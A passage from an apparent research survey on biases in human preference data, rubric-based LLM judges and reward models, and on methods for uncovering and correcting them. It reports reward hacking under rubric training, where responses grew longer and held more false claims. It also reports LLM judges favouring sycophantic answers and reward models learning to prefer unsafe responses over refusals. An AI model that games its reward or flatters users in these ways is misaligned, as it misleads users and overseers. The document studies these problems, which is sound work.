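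The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the weight in the rubrics rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6 percent concerned avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, responses grew longer and contained more false claims. A rubric with no criterion for length can thus reintroduce a length bias by rewarding added content. The evidence is correlational because the team did not try rubrics with more penalties. Another limitation is that the judges without rubrics were also language models.

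Several 2026 papers propose remedies or ways to study the problem. *Rubric Dropout* removes random criteria at each training step, so the chatbot trains against a changing list. But if a rubric mostly rewards including things, a random part of it usually will too, so dropping criteria can't supply missing penalties. *RubricArmor* tries to repair defects in the rubric before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a rubric judge, much as Ye and colleagues planted biases in labels, so that they can identify when a chatbot starts to exploit them.

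### Does the overall impression leak into each criterion?

Teachers who like an essay may also mark its grammar generously, which psychologists call the halo effect. If language models do the same, criteria fixed in advance will protect against bias no better than reasons invented afterwards.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare chatbots' responses on five criteria and then overall, without telling them how to weigh the criteria. The table shows how closely each criterion's score tracked the overall score, averaged over the judges.

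| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations compare the scores of chatbots, not of single responses. Chatbots that write well may also know more, which would produce high correlations without any leakage. The correlations also don't show whether style determined the verdict or a general impression determined the style score.

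The team also altered one chatbot's responses and measured how far its overall score fell. Changing an important fact in each response lowered it by 13 percent, compressing the responses as far as possible lowered it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent. This is good evidence that the judge gave tone too much weight, although the comparison is somewhat uneven because sarcasm affected the whole response and the error only one fact. It is weaker evidence of leakage, which would require the *correctness* score to fall when an accurate response became sarcastic.

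*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with four judges, found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. The criterion scores also failed to explain 26 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, and up to 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A judge's overall verdict may therefore have little to do with its criterion scores, which supports combining the scores outside the judge, as *Open Rubric System* does.

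Another precaution is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge can't copy one score from another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this on student essays. It measured halo as the correlation between a judge's sub-scores that remained after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and the judge's severity. In an exploratory test of six cheaper judges, separate calls reduced median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. Trained human raters showed halo too. In the best-matched comparison, which covered newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, no judge showed more halo than the worse of two human raters, though Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unsettled.

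Judging criteria together can also change individual verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on medical responses when a judge sees one criterion at a time and when it sees them all. For Qwen3-32B, 88.7 percent of individual verdicts stayed the same, but only 36 percent of responses, which could have up to ten criteria each, kept all their verdicts. Repeated runs agreed at least 98 percent of the time, so random variation does not explain the changes. The paper proposes training judges to reproduce their one-at-a-time verdicts, which makes them more consistent but would preserve any bias in those verdicts.

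Separate calls don't prevent all leakage, because a judge that scores only correctness still reads the whole response, including its tone and length. They also don't remove errors that judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities but writes no text. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. For the HelpSteer2 ratings, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. The pattern also held when the language models scored all the criteria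 together.

Some of the disagreement between models and people may come from unstated conventions for using a rating scale, but a second model's agreement is still weak evidence that a criterion score is right. Jev, a judge that gives no reasons, was significantly less accurate than a language model in only four of 27 comparisons, and more accurate in another four. With the criteria already fixed, the judges that could reason in words had no clear advantage in accuracy over Jev.

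## Inferring the reasons from many choices

A rubric can't show a developer what influenced the people who labelled a dataset. Asking annotators one at a time can miss it too, because a bias is a pattern across choices. Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time. In one annotator's twenty choices, chance typically moves that share by about 11 percentage points, so nobody would notice the bias, including the annotator. In 10,000 choices, chance typically moves it by only about half a point, so the bias is easy to detect.

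The simplest way to look for such patterns is to add suspected biases to the Bradley–Terry model. *MedArena* (2026), which compares chatbots using clinicians' votes, models the probability that a clinician prefers response A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k w_k\,\Delta f_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general skill of the two chatbots, and $\Delta f_k$ is the difference between their responses in one style feature, such as length, headings, lists, bold text or citations. A large positive $w_k$ means clinicians tend to favour that feature even when the chatbots are equally skilled. But this regression can only find a bias if someone thought to include the relevant feature. In newer methods, a program proposes the features.

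### Features that nobody listed in advance

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets without choosing features beforehand. They started with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each pair of responses, they subtracted one embedding from the other. This left 1,536 numbers that describe how the responses differ but that a reader cannot interpret.

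They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a list of features and rebuilds each input from only a few of them:

$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction in the space of the 1,536 numbers. The value $z_j$ is positive if response A has more of feature $j$, negative if B has more, and zero if the feature plays no part. On average, only four of the 32 values are nonzero. Because each pair uses so few features, a feature tends to represent one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis.

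Next, a language model describes what distinguishes the responses in five pairs with large values of a feature. A second model judges which response better fits the description in each of 300 other pairs. The team keeps a description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when the team used principal component analysis instead of a sparse autoencoder.

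Only the last step uses the preference labels. For each feature, the team fits

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{length}}\big)$$

and converts $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response wins if it has the feature and the difference in length stays the same.

The earlier steps are useful by themselves because they show which preferences a dataset could reveal. If the responses never differ in a feature, no number of labels will show whether people like it. In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators got the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers the question. Community Alignment's responses differ more in content, because one model was told to write several answers with diverse values.

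Together, this handful of readable features recovered about two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over chance in predicting preferences. The share was 93 percent on votes from Chatbot Arena but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. In the two-weight example, their method could find the weight on length but probably not the weight on correctness.

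The inferred features also overlap with the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the team did not use these explanations to find the features. A language model judged that 60.4 percent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3 percent for four inactive features picked at random. The test is lenient, since random features match a third of the time, but the gap is too large to be chance.

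### Reddit, Arena and paid annotators

The datasets often show conflicting preferences about the same feature. Reddit users, whose upvotes serve as labels, prefer informal language and jokes. The paid annotators behind HH-RLHF and PRISM dislike both, and in PRISM the dislike of an informal tone is the largest effect the team compared across datasets. Some of this difference may arise because Reddit users vote on other people's comments while the annotators judge chatbots. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture receives contradictory signals about tone.

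The conflict over refusals matters more. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. The team read the pairs with the strongest values of this feature and found responses that rightly refused toxic requests, often paired with responses that supplied unsafe content. Among HH-RLHF annotators, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered a response's win rate by 14 points.

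Movva's team then tried to repair the Arena data by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature. They trained a small reward model on the result, and accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25. The "37%" gain in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points. Scores on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

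This is good evidence that the votes against refusals taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers, since changing them changed what it learnt. The explanation also revealed a bias and then helped to remove it. But the developers decided for themselves that the voters were wrong and reversed their choices, without asking annotators to judge the 1,000 pairs again. That is easy to defend for toxic requests but would be harder for jokes.

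### Turning choices into principles

Inverse Constitutional AI looks for reasons in the form of written rules. It reverses Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses by a list of principles that people wrote. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and search for a short list of principles that would reproduce them:

1. A language model sees each pair with its label and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". One version of the prompt asks for good qualities and another asks for bad ones.
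2. A program groups similar rules together.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. The language model applies every remaining rule to every pair and votes for one response or marks the rule as irrelevant. The program compares these votes with the labels.
5. The program drops rules that mislead more often than they help or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

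To test the resulting list, the team gave it to a language model and measured how often the model's choices matched the original labels. They first used three small datasets whose rules they had written themselves. The table shows average agreement over six runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Rules behind the labels | Judge without principles | Judge with inferred principles |
|---|---|---|
| Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry | 38% | 87% |
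| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| The same three rules reversed | 0% | 84% |

The method therefore recovered preferences that the model did not share, including perverse ones. But each dataset had only 30 pairs, and the judge was tested on the same pairs that produced the principles. A harder test reversed human labels from AlpacaEval and used new pairs. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27 percent without principles to 66 percent with them. On the original labels, agreement fell slightly, from 73 to 68 percent, so the principles put ordinary preferences into words but did not make them easier to predict.

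The testing in step 4 is essential. When the team skipped both the testing and the filtering and picked principles at random, agreement on the reversed rules fell from 84 to 31 percent. A language model can always propose a plausible reason for one choice, as Just and colleagues' rationales showed, but most such reasons don't explain other choices.

Findeis and colleagues also searched real data for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 labels. Preferring the response with a numbered list matched 62 percent of the Arena labels to which it applied, 72 percent in PRISM and 73 percent in AlpacaEval. Preferring neutrality over information matched 58 percent in PRISM but 41 percent in Arena, where users went against this principle more often than not.

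Preferring a response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 percent of Arena labels and 58 percent of PRISM labels. This doesn't prove a length bias, because the model treated the rule as relevant to 97 percent of pairs, and that many pairs can hardly contain an overlong response. Voters probably tended to choose the longer response, and the rule's wording adds the claim that it was too long.

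Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's ten leading features per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The latter's lists missed Arena users' preference for unsafe answers and for formatting. Keeping only ten features may partly explain the omission, since Findeis and colleagues had found the preference for numbered lists when they tested 400 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on one safety dataset, and each method found patterns that the other missed.

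### Who supplies the missing rules?

A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when two of them conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, 2026) measured how much this matters by applying the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two procedures chose the same response only 73 percent of the time. The language model matched 64.5 percent of the human labels, and the majority vote matched 60.7 percent.

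The language model probably leads because it fills gaps in the list of principles with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy comes from those preferences rather than from the listed principles. Clifford and colleagues narrowed the gap by discarding weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones with examples of where they failed. The majority vote's accuracy rose to 64.6 percent and the language model's to 65.5, though the two still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs.

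Models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when the same model was asked twice. Rewriting the principles barely improved agreement between models.

### Weights for each domain

Regression avoids some of this ambiguity because it gives each reason an explicit weight. A single set of weights can still mislead if people want different things from legal advice and recipes. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) therefore splits each weight into a part shared by all domains and a part specific to one. It covers eight domains, including five from Reddit, and explains the choices of people, two reward models and nine versions of language-model judges.

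A language model first proposes concepts, such as clarity or expertise, that might explain the choices in each domain. For each pair, it then marks which response better fits each relevant concept, with 1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. These marks form a vector $x$, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The weights for domain $d$ are $b + s^{(d)}$, where $b$ is shared and $s^{(d)}$ is the domain's own adjustment. Training minimises

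$$\sum_{d}\sum_{i}\Big[\ell\big(y_i,(b+s^{(d)})^{\top}x_i\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(y_i,b^{\top}x_i\big)\Big] + \lambda_b\lVert b\rVert_1 + \lambda_s\sum_d \lVert s^{(d)}\rVert_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss. The term with $\alpha$ trains the shared weights to predict well on their own, so that they can be used in a new domain. The last two terms penalise the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and keeps the explanation short. The model correctly predicted about 66 percent of human choices, as well as the best language-model judge in the comparison.

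Good predictions don't prove that the weights are right, so Calderon and colleagues tested whether the explanations were useful. In their Judge Hack test, they took the four concepts with the largest weights for a judge and told another model to consider them when answering. The judge then compared these answers with ordinary ones. The table gives the win rates, counting a tie as half a win, and includes a control that used four random concepts.

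| Judge | Model writing the answers | Judge's top concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| QRM (reward model) | GPT-4o mini | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| QRM (reward model) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% |

The judge's own concepts beat random ones by 10 to 21 points in every row. This is better evidence than prediction alone, because the team used the weights to change the answers and the verdicts changed accordingly. But telling a model to sound authoritative may also change the length and formatting of its answers, so the test doesn't show that the authoritative tone itself changed the verdicts.

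The other test, Tie Break, used pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the responses swapped places. The team asked the judge which response better fitted four concepts and checked the answer against human choices. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, random concepts raised agreement with people by 1.8 points over leaving the tie unresolved, and the concepts that mattered most to people raised it by 2.9. The largest gain, 5.2 points, came from concepts that people weighted much more than the judge did. The advantage was smaller on pairs where Flash had changed its verdict after reasoning step by step. Asking it again without the reasoning raised agreement on those pairs by 6.2 points, and the best concepts raised it by 7.8.

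A judge that agrees more closely with people isn't necessarily less biased. GPT-4o gave accuracy and factuality some of its largest weights, while the human voters, mostly Reddit users, gave them none. Calderon and colleagues suggest that non-expert voters reward answers that sound knowledgeable because they can't check the content. If so, moving a judge's weights closer to people's would sometimes make it worse.

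### Features that vary together

The problem of the two weights could also explain the zero weight on accuracy. The penalty on absolute size doesn't solve that problem, because all three fits in that example have the same total weight. If answers that sound expert are usually accurate, and the language model marks expertise more reliably than accuracy, the regression may give all the weight to expertise even if voters cared about both.

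Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that an analyst can separate the effects of several features only if every combination of them can occur in the data. When two features nearly always occur together, separating their effects takes a great deal of data. Movva and colleagues control for length but not for other features, so the 19 points that Markdown formatting adds on Arena may be partly due to better organisation.

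A further problem arises when voters write their own prompts, because what they ask can be related to what they like. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon and like such answers more than other users would. A regression on their votes would make it look as if people in general like jargon. The votes against refusals on Arena may be skewed in a similar way. The users who see a refusal are largely those who asked for something a model might refuse, so the 31 points may not reflect how other Arena users would judge the same pair.

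Controlled comparisons can check such weights. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) fitted a regression to language models' preferences among numbers and names, then built pairs that differed in one feature and were otherwise as similar as possible. The regression predicted the win rates in these pairs well, with correlations of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. Developers can run similar checks on a trained reward model by editing the responses it scores, but nobody can vary the clarity of an essay as cleanly as a feature that a program can compute, such as whether a number is a multiple of ten.

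A feature can be worth finding even if it did not influence annotators. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that a judge can learn to rely on any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not it caused them.

### When the description is wrong or incomplete

A description can pass Movva and colleagues' check and still fit its feature poorly. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, though such a description explains only roughly 3 percent of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33. The team treats descriptions as starting points and advises readers to look at the pairs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) makes a related criticism of work on sparse autoencoders inside language models. It argues that researchers need a way to identify which features match human concepts,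 beyond saying that many do and some don't.

The features that predict best may also be the hardest to describe. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same kind of sparse autoencoder to the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The autoencoder produced 18 features with valid descriptions, but these predicted the verdicts only modestly, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained to predict the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of 32 had valid descriptions.

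Some of what people prefer may be impossible to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models given whole texts with models given only scores on written criteria and the results of programs. The 42 tasks ranged from predicting which jokes win votes to which papers win prizes. They also estimated how much undiscovered criteria could add. The criteria fell short in every field, most of all in peer review and creative writing. In maths they missed 8 to 26 percent of the preference, depending on the task. Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out several other explanations for the remainder, but not to have proved that it is tacit knowledge.

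### A pattern that is nobody's reason

A description of people's choices can be accurate and still misstate the reasons for them. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. The annotators were probably rejecting digressions, because when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators do not appear to have been hostile to the subject, since three quarters of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices could nevertheless learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

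Averages can also hide opposite preferences. The same annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but the team estimates that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. For those people, the inferred reason is the opposite of the true one. They could correct it if a developer showed it to them, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with film tastes, but most preference datasets contain too few choices per person to identify such annotators.

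## Testing a trained reward model with controlled changes

A preference dataset contains only the pairs that people judged, but a trained reward model can score any text. To test whether it rewards length, a researcher can lengthen a response, keep its other features the same and compare the two scores. Under this approach, a reward model's reasons are the features that change its score when someone alters them, regardless of the reasons its annotators gave or the explanations it writes.

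In the two-weight example, a controlled change in padding would distinguish the three fits, because one added unit raises a response's score by 0 points under (2,0), 1 under (1,1) and 2 under (0,2). A single counterfactual pair, in which the responses differ as nearly as possible in only one feature, is enough to show which fit the model learned, but the annotators' weights could still be any of the three.

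### Five suspected biases

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for biases towards five features: needless length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites of each answer and ignored the originals, so that both versions would have the traces GPT-4o's editing leaves, such as smoother phrasing.

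One question asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions, which a chatbot asks when a request is ambiguous. The specific answer describes the shift to models such as BERT and GPT and training on ambiguous dialogues. The vague one gives a phrase or two each to data, methods, evaluation, applications and future directions. Suppose a reward model gives the specific answer an invented score of 1.2 and the vague one 1.7. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply a 62 percent chance that the vague answer is preferred. The pair then counts towards the model's *skew*, the share of pairs in which it scores the altered response higher. In the published verdicts, most of the three people who judged this pair chose the specific answer, so it also counts towards *miscalibration*, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. Neither measure takes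 into account the size of the gap between the scores.

The team tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset, Skywork. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, while people chose it 33.7 percent of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 percent, and the models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49 percent of pairs, so the models predicted people's choices on jargon no better than chance.

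For lists, by contrast, the reward models mostly agreed with people. They chose the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6 percent of pairs. Because the test uses people's choices as the standard, it doesn't count even a very strong preference for lists as bias if people share it. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6 percent of pairs, so similar averages can hide many individual disagreements. Three language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the agreeable version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with roughly 50 percent for people.

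The human judgments used as the standard are themselves unreliable for some features. The paper's agreement rates imply that, leaving out ties and three-way splits, all three judges agreed on 57 percent of the vagueness pairs but only 16 percent of the length pairs. With so many two-to-one votes on length, three other judges might well have produced different majorities, so some of the apparent miscalibration on length is probably noise. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those pairs required expert knowledge.

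### How much comes from the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 percent.

The figures for jargon are consistent with the two-weights explanation. In ordinary pairs, people slightly favoured the response with jargon, perhaps because experts use technical terms and also tend to be right. When a rewrite added jargon and little else, people chose it only 20.9 percent of the time. The reward models, which had learned from the ordinary pairs, favoured jargon at a rate between these two. But the questions and the judges also differed between the two sets, so confounding is only one possible explanation.

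The paper also reports the average correlation between the five features and choices on the rewritten pairs, which is +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the difference in sign matters more, because people's choices went slightly against these features while the model's favoured them. Neither result proves that the training data caused the biases, since a reward model could also inherit them from the language model it was built from.

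Comparing the same kind of model trained with and without a dataset gives more direct evidence. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 features in the conversations of the HH-RLHF dataset, then regressed the scores of two reward models on these labels. Both models were trained on the same other data, but only one was also trained on HH-RLHF. Harmlessness lowered a response's score by 0.85 points in the model trained without HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 in the model trained with it. Eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points without HH-RLHF and 0.81 with it. So training on HH-RLHF led the model to reward harmlessness, as intended, while the reward for eloquence came from elsewhere. These regression weights are hard to interpret when features vary together, but the team also tested edited responses. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone made the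 reward model's scores disagree with the human labels more often.

### Training on added pairs

If a reward model has learned a bias from unbalanced data, new training pairs can restore the balance. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They then trained the model to prefer the original preferred response to the altered one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and, for lists and jargon, added 250 ordinary examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

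| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were larger than chance could explain. The reward models had already rewarded lists about as much as people did and agreeable answers slightly less, so making them reward either feature less was more likely to do harm than good.

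The method can overcorrect because the altered response always loses. In the two-weight example, the original labels fix the sum of the weights at 2. Suppose we add pairs in which the correct answer is one unit shorter and wins 95 percent of the time. Then $w_c - w_l = 2.94$, which gives $w_c = 2.47$ and $w_l = -0.47$. The model now penalises length instead of ignoring it, even where a longer answer is needed.

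Something like this seems to have happened to widely used reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct one. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, and so sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty.

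Fein and colleagues corrected the models without retraining them. They averaged the internal states that a reward model produces for padded answers, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from each internal state $h$ before the model computed its score:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers in both kinds of model without lowering accuracy. It also reduced the penalty for hedging and a preference based on the order of answers. It did little to reduce sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models, probably because no single direction captures them.

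*RewardExplainer* adds training pairs that target biases revealed by its own explanations and, as a control, tests the same amount of ordinary preference data. For one reward model, accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent with the targeted pairs and to 76.2 percent with ordinary ones. On a second bias test, it rose from 69.0 to 74.5 percent with targeted pairs and to 70.1 percent with ordinary ones. Extra data of any kind therefore accounts for most of the first gain but little of the second.

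### Which change flips the choice

Counterfactual pairs can also explain a single verdict. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from two responses that a reward model has already compared. They use 15 named attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity, and proceed in three steps:

1. GPT-4o finds the words in each response that bear on an attribute.
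2. It edits around those words, making the winning response worse on that attribute or the losing response better.
3. The reward model compares each edited response with the other original.

If editing an attribute flips the reward model's choice, the edit is a *counterfactual* and the attribute mattered a good deal. If the choice stays the same, the edit is a *semifactual*. The model's sensitivity to an attribute is measured by the share of choices that flip when that attribute is edited across many comparisons.

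In one example, a user makes a request about a phone number. One response withholds private information, and the other tries to identify the number's owner. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred the response that withheld the information. Editing any one of five attributes, including assertiveness and relevance, reversed the first model's choice. For the second model, which was trained on harmlessness data, only edits to sensitivity and informativeness did so. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had better reasons for the same choice.

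A flip also depends on how close the original scores were. If the winner leads by 0.2 points, almost any edit that worsens it will reverse the result, but if it leads by 5, hardly any edit will. Flip rates are therefore safer for comparing attributes within one reward model than for comparing models. The size of the score change avoids this problem, and the team used it to pick out typical examples. In one, about betting on dog fights, the better reward model scored a refusal higher after an edit made the refusal disrespectful to the user.

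### Features inside the reward model

Some developers build the reward model so that its features are open to inspection from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, present SARM. They first train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to differences between responses, on the internal states of a Llama 3 language model halfway through its layers. They then discard the later layers and compute the reward directly from the features:

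$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i} w_i\, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is at the end of the response, and $w_i$ is a weight learned from ordinary pairwise labels. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model nearly twice its size, so the readable design did not reduce accuracy.

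The sum is exact, but the names of its terms are GPT-4o's guesses, written after reading passages that activate each feature. One feature with a positive weight is called "Ethical considerations". Two of its three published examples fit that name: a warning about asking for sensitive information by email and a proposal to discuss equality. The third is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If the feature mainly responds to polite closings, the name is wrong and SARM is rewarding courtesy.

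Zhang and colleagues tested whether features control the reward as their meanings suggest. They found the feature most associated with safe responses in one dataset and multiplied its weight, $w_i$, by a constant. In another dataset, scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. But changing $w_i$ necessarily changes the score of every response in which the feature is active, and no others. The test therefore shows only that the feature is active mainly in safe responses, and it would give the same result if the feature responded to the phrase "I'm sorry". The researchers acknowledge that their features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

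*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar association. It keeps the 128 features active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. A small network then combines them, so a feature no longer has one fixed weight that a reader could look up.

Editing the text would give better evidence of what a feature represents. If a feature stands for ethical considerations, adding them to a response should activate it, and adding a polite closing should not. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into training. It reserves one feature for each named attribute. The length feature, for example, is trained to follow differences in word count and to move in the right direction when a rewrite lengthens or shortens a response. Reducing the reward's dependence on several such features raised average accuracy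 across five reward models from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on the hard part of RM-Bench. The names are more trustworthy than SARM's because people chose them before training, but the method can find only attributes that someone has listed.

### Edits that change more than one thing

These tests assume that each edit changes only what it is meant to. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else, which is nearly impossible. In their example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day, and a mention of cortisol. A reward model that prefers it may be rewarding information or technical vocabulary rather than length. The vague answer about clarification questions has a similar flaw, because it uses labelled headings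 while the specific answer is in prose. Since the reward models strongly favoured structure, they may have preferred the vague answer for its headings rather than its vagueness.

Rewriting a text twice cancels the changes GPT-4o makes to every text, but not what it adds whenever it lengthens one. *BiasReducer* has the same limit, since it sets aside only the changes that different kinds of rewrite share.

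*RewardExplainer* applies a stricter test. For each proposed reason, an editor adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, working from the exact passages that show it. The reason passes if the first score rises and the second falls. If the editor merely improved the prose each time, both scores would rise and the reason would fail. Reasons from Jiang and colleagues' list of attributes passed 19 to 23 percent of the time, those from GPT-4o 35 to 38 percent, and those from the trained explainer 38 to 48 percent. Most plausible explanations of a reward model are therefore wrong, or at least unconfirmed. Even a reason that passes may do so because of something else that always changes with it, as length does when facts are added or removed.

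Crossing two features, as Fein and colleagues did, makes the test more robust. They compared a wrong answer with both a short and a long correct one, to see whether length changed which answer the model scored higher while correctness stayed the same. But this works best in subjects such as maths, where a program can check the answer.

### Biases nobody thought to test

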